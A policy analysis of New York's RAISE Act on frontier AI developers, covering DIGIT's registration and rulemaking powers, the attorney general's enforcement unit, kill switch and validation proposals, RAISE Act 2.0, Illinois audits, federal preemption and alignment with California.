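DIGIT, the office that administers the act, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Large frontier developers use it to file the disclosure statement they need to operate in New York. DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so anyone will be able to see which developers consider themselves covered and ask about any that are missing.

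On 21 September, Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). As deputy director, he will oversee the rollout of the law.

Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, called ASSET, on 17 November. EconoTimes reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. The unit will also draft policy proposals, so lawyers who find conduct the act does not cover can propose changes to it. In September, James's office publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. The portal could give the unit sources inside the companies, although the 2026 text does not protect employees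 who come forward.

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, the Binghamton University center that is to help DIGIT review frameworks, is backed by $55 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The center will run independent safety tests of frontier models with experts from institutions around the state, according to PYMNTS's *New York Launches AI Safety Center Ahead of RAISE Act Deadline* (2026). CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) adds that researchers will study whether people can manipulate AI systems and whether the systems can produce dangerous results.

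The center's findings will have no legal force of their own. If its testers found that a model on sale could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, the developer would not have to withdraw it. But if the developer's framework promised certain safeguards for any model with that ability, the attorney general could use the test as evidence that the company had broken its promise. The center can test a released model much as a customer would, but it would need the developer's permission to test an unreleased one.

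DIGIT may also share the confidential reports it receives. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending them to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. If another state gave its officials the power to stop a release, which New York's officials lack, they could use it in response to these reports.

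### What section 1429 allows

Section 1429 of the 2026 text gives DIGIT its general power to write rules. It authorizes the office to adopt regulations to implement the act "as needed". The office also "may consider" further requirements to report or publish information if it determines that they would help safety and transparency. The section's examples are providing information about what happened after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office.

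A court would probably read the two sentences together and let DIGIT adopt the requirement. Read literally, "may consider" only allows DIGIT to think about a requirement, which it could do without permission. DWT calls the rulemaking authority broad, which is fair for rules about information.

DIGIT could use this power to restore much of the disclosure that legislators cut from the 2025 text. For instance, it could require developers to report thefts of model weights that hurt nobody. The definition of a critical safety incident leaves out such thefts, and DIGIT cannot rewrite it, but it could adopt a separate rule because the examples in section 1429 are not a complete list.

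It could also ask for unredacted frameworks. In the New York State Senate's copy of the 2026 text, a developer may make redactions when it "publishes" a document, and sending a document to an office is not publishing it. A rule on sending frameworks could therefore give officials most of the access they would have had under the 2025 text. Developers would worry about journalists requesting the full versions. The act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the freedom of information law but does not mention frameworks, so developers would have to rely on that law's general exception for trade secrets.

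It is less clear whether DIGIT could require a developer to mitigate a risk. An official could argue that it could, because the act requires frameworks to cover "applying mitigations", section 1429 mentions safety as well as transparency, and the legislature's findings call for due care. On this view, a rule requiring every developer to filter questions about dangerous viruses would only implement the act.

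This argument is weak. If the first sentence of section 1429 allowed DIGIT to impose any measure that safety required, legislators would hardly have needed a second sentence about reporting. The act's penalty clause lists the failures for which the attorney general can sue, and breaking a regulation on mitigations is not one of them. The legislature also repealed the safeguards duty, which is even stronger evidence against the argument.

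New York's highest court has stopped agencies from making this kind of policy. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), it struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking. The council had broad statutory power over public health, but it had weighed health against economic interests on its own, on a subject where legislators had repeatedly failed to agree. A developer challenging a DIGIT rule on mitigations could go further and argue that legislators did agree and chose disclosure.

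DIGIT has more freedom to specify what a framework must contain. It could decide that describing a subject "in detail" means giving a measurable threshold, naming the mitigation for each tier and stating when the company would refuse to deploy a model. A framework without these would not be a "compliant document", so the attorney general could seek a penalty. A developer could still write that it would never refuse, because the rule could not require a particular answer. But few companies would want to publish that, and a company that made a firmer promise would have to keep it.

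DIGIT can also use its yearly report, due from January 2028, to ask legislators for more power.

### Proposals in Albany

On 15 May 2026, before that report came out, Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), which would order DIGIT to set minimum standards for frameworks by 1 July 2028. The standards would have to "prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill brings back the word "unreasonable", which made the deployment limit hard to apply, but DIGIT would have to interpret it first, so a developer could read the regulations instead of guessing what a judge would find unreasonable.

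DIGIT would have to consult developers, academics, the attorney general and civil society groups, and review the standards every year. The bill does not itself forbid any deployment, but the standards could require every framework to include a promise to withhold a model in certain circumstances. The act already makes it unlawful for a developer to break its framework, so legislators could restore a deployment limit this way without writing one into the statute.

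At her press conference on 21 September, Hochul said the state could look into an AI "kill switch", which would let a company or the government turn off a model in an emergency. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, calls this a significant about-face for a governor who had weakened the act a year earlier. Her tone had changed, but she only suggested exploring the idea, and a kill switch is different from the rule she had removed.

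A bill in Congress by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, shows what such a law might require. According to Spangler, the bill would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or "fully shut down" the AI systems it covers. A company could comply and still release a very dangerous model, as long as it could turn the model off. Somebody would also have to notice the danger in time, which OpenAI allegedly failed to do during the attack on Hugging Face. And a developer that has published a model's weights cannot switch off copies running on other people's machines.

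A kill switch requirement meets Hochul's stated objection that the original act was not specific enough, because it specifies something a company has to build. She has accepted specific rules about conduct elsewhere, signing a law on 28 October, co-sponsored by Bores, that prohibits companion chatbots from encouraging suicide or self-harm among minors, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*. That law does not show that she would accept a general ban on unreasonable risk.

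The TERMINATOR Act, a state bill that was new in September, would build on the RAISE Act "in several significant ways", according to Clark (2026) in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*. Neither that description nor the bill's name is evidence that it would limit deployment.

Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0 at the end of October. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York. DIGIT could also limit the computing power a company uses for training and for automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks.

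The deployment limit in the 2025 text applied to every large developer without any official having to act. Under the new bill, as StateScoop describes it, officials would act case by case. They would have to learn of a danger before a company publishes its model's weights, because a court order cannot bring them back. However, the new bill's limits on computing could stop a company from building a dangerous model in the first place, while the 2025 text did not restrict training.

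Most of the bill's other provisions would give officials the information they need. Developers would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated. They would also have to report any significant increase in a model's risk, or in their ability to automate research, within 72 hours. State-licensed examiners would evaluate the companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which supports the bill, told StateScoop that the examiners need enough expertise to keep companies from "being able to run circles around them". He said outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack had only a few days and limited access to company information.

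The bill would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, a much higher threshold than the 2025 text's $100 million in computing costs. Because the threshold is based on spending, a young company with no revenue could still be covered. BKReader reports penalties of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. A first violation lasting 30 days could cost a company $30 million, the 2025 text's maximum for a repeat violation.

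This table covers the New York proposals whose main terms are public, including the City Council's bills.

| Proposal | What could stop or restrict a model | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards for frameworks | A promise that DIGIT's standards require in the framework | Senate Internet and Technology Committee, 15 May 2026 |
| Kill switch | A shutdown in an emergency | Governor's remarks, 21 September 2026 |
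| City Council bills | Failing outside validation | Council hearing, 5 October 2026 |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | A court order, or a limit on computing power | Senate Rules Committee, 2 November 2026 |

Any of the state bills that have not passed when the 2025–2026 legislative session ends will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January 2027 with new numbers. The sponsors would then be asking for stricter rules in the same month that the 2026 text takes effect. Opponents can say that the state should first see how that law works. Gounardes can reply that the incidents of 2026 have already shown its limits, which is how he and Wright justified the new bill.

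### The City Council

New York City may act separately. Under bills that Council Speaker Julie Menin presented on 25 September, companies could sell an AI system in the city only if it had a kill switch and had passed outside validation. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the bills would also pay whistleblowers who disclose violations. New Yorkers could sue an AI company if they were harmed by a tool whose safeguards someone had bypassed.

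The validation requirement comes close to a limit on deployment, because a system that failed could presumably not be offered in the city, whatever its developer thought of the risk. Its strictness would depend on the test. If evaluators only checked that developers had followed their own procedures, they would stop very few models. If they had to judge whether the remaining danger was acceptable, they would face the same difficulties as a judge applying the 2025 text.

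The City Council invited the chief executives of five developers to a hearing on 5 October, where all 51 council members could question the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent other representatives instead. McDonough (2026) covered the hearing for City & State in *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing*.

The validation bill would require companies to hold back a model automatically if it fails an independent test. If 張's account is right, all four companies declined to promise this. A developer might fear that an automatic rule would let a badly designed test block a safe model, and want to dispute the result before delaying a release. But if the developer decides the dispute, the test is only advisory. The council could address both concerns by letting companies appeal a failed test to an independent body and keeping the model off the market during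 the appeal.

A developer could also challenge the city's power to pass such a law, arguing that the state has already settled how to regulate frontier models. But the RAISE Act, unlike SB 53, does not expressly override local laws, and the city could cite Section 1424, which makes the act's duties "cumulative" with those under "other law". The challenge would still be serious, because a ban on selling an unvalidated model goes well beyond anything the state requires.

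### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 provides for closer checks on developers' claims than New York's law does. It requires third-party safety auditors and takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch. AEI still groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

That grouping makes sense, because an audit can make disclosure more reliable without limiting what a company may release. Suppose a developer's framework promises five tests before each release. An auditor with access to its records could find that it ran only four, but could not find that it broke the law by promising too few unless the law set a minimum.

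Illinois will also test the Consumer Technology Association's objection that too few people are qualified to carry out the kind of audits New York's sponsors dropped in June 2025. If auditors there prove competent and independent, New York could adopt the same requirement with less risk. If companies can easily find lenient auditors, the state licenses in the RAISE Act 2.0 will look more necessary.

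New York might benefit from the Illinois audits even without a new law. DIGIT could use section 1429 to require developers to send it copies of their safety audits for other states. Such a rule would cost companies little, since the audits would already exist, and it would require only disclosure.

### Federal preemption

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court to invalidate the law or Congress to override it.

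A lawsuit can still lead a state to change its law before any judge rules. The task force's first target was Colorado, and Gioino reports that the state "gutted its own law" five weeks after the suit began. The suit may not have been the only reason, because Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law once. There appears to be no federal suit against the RAISE Act so far, and New York's officials spent the fall preparing to enforce it.

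A challenge might rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that lets courts strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate trade or burden it too heavily. The 2026 text applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which MultiState thinks could help protect it. A court order restricting a model's deployment in New York would have the same advantage. The limits on computing power in the RAISE Act 2.0 would be more vulnerable, since a California company that trains its models in Texas could argue that New York was regulating work done entirely elsewhere.

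Congress could prevent New York from returning to deployment limits by passing a law that overrides state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a bill, but later proposals have combined a ban with federal rules. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed blocking state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress passed their proposal in early 2027 and it covered frontier models, New York could not return to a deployment limit before 2030.

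A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. New Yorkers would be covered by a federal limit on deployment, but their state could no longer set its own. Bores has said that a national standard would be best, so a supporter of the 2025 text could reasonably accept that exchange. The protection would then depend on whether federal officials used their power, since state officials could not step in if they didn't.

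Another bipartisan effort was still at an early stage. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026.

The White House still objects to state laws. An official told Spangler that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". Her criticism gives her a political reason to support further rules, although it does not commit her to any specific ones.

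### Matching California

The December 2025 agreement gave New York's legislators a practical reason not to change the law again. New York's and California's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are so similar that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical, and a developer can probably write one framework in enough detail to satisfy both states.

Minimum standards in New York would not necessarily stop a developer from using one framework for both states. The developer could write its framework to New York's standards and publish the same document in California, which lets companies promise more than its law requires. A deployment limit would have a larger effect, because a company might have to withhold a model in New York that it could lawfully release in California. It could then offer different models in the two states or withhold the model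 in both.

California's law may change, however. Newsom's recent proposals also include a kill switch, and Hochul was following his lead when she raised the idea. If California adopts one, companies and officials who want the two laws to match will have a reason to support a new conduct rule in New York.
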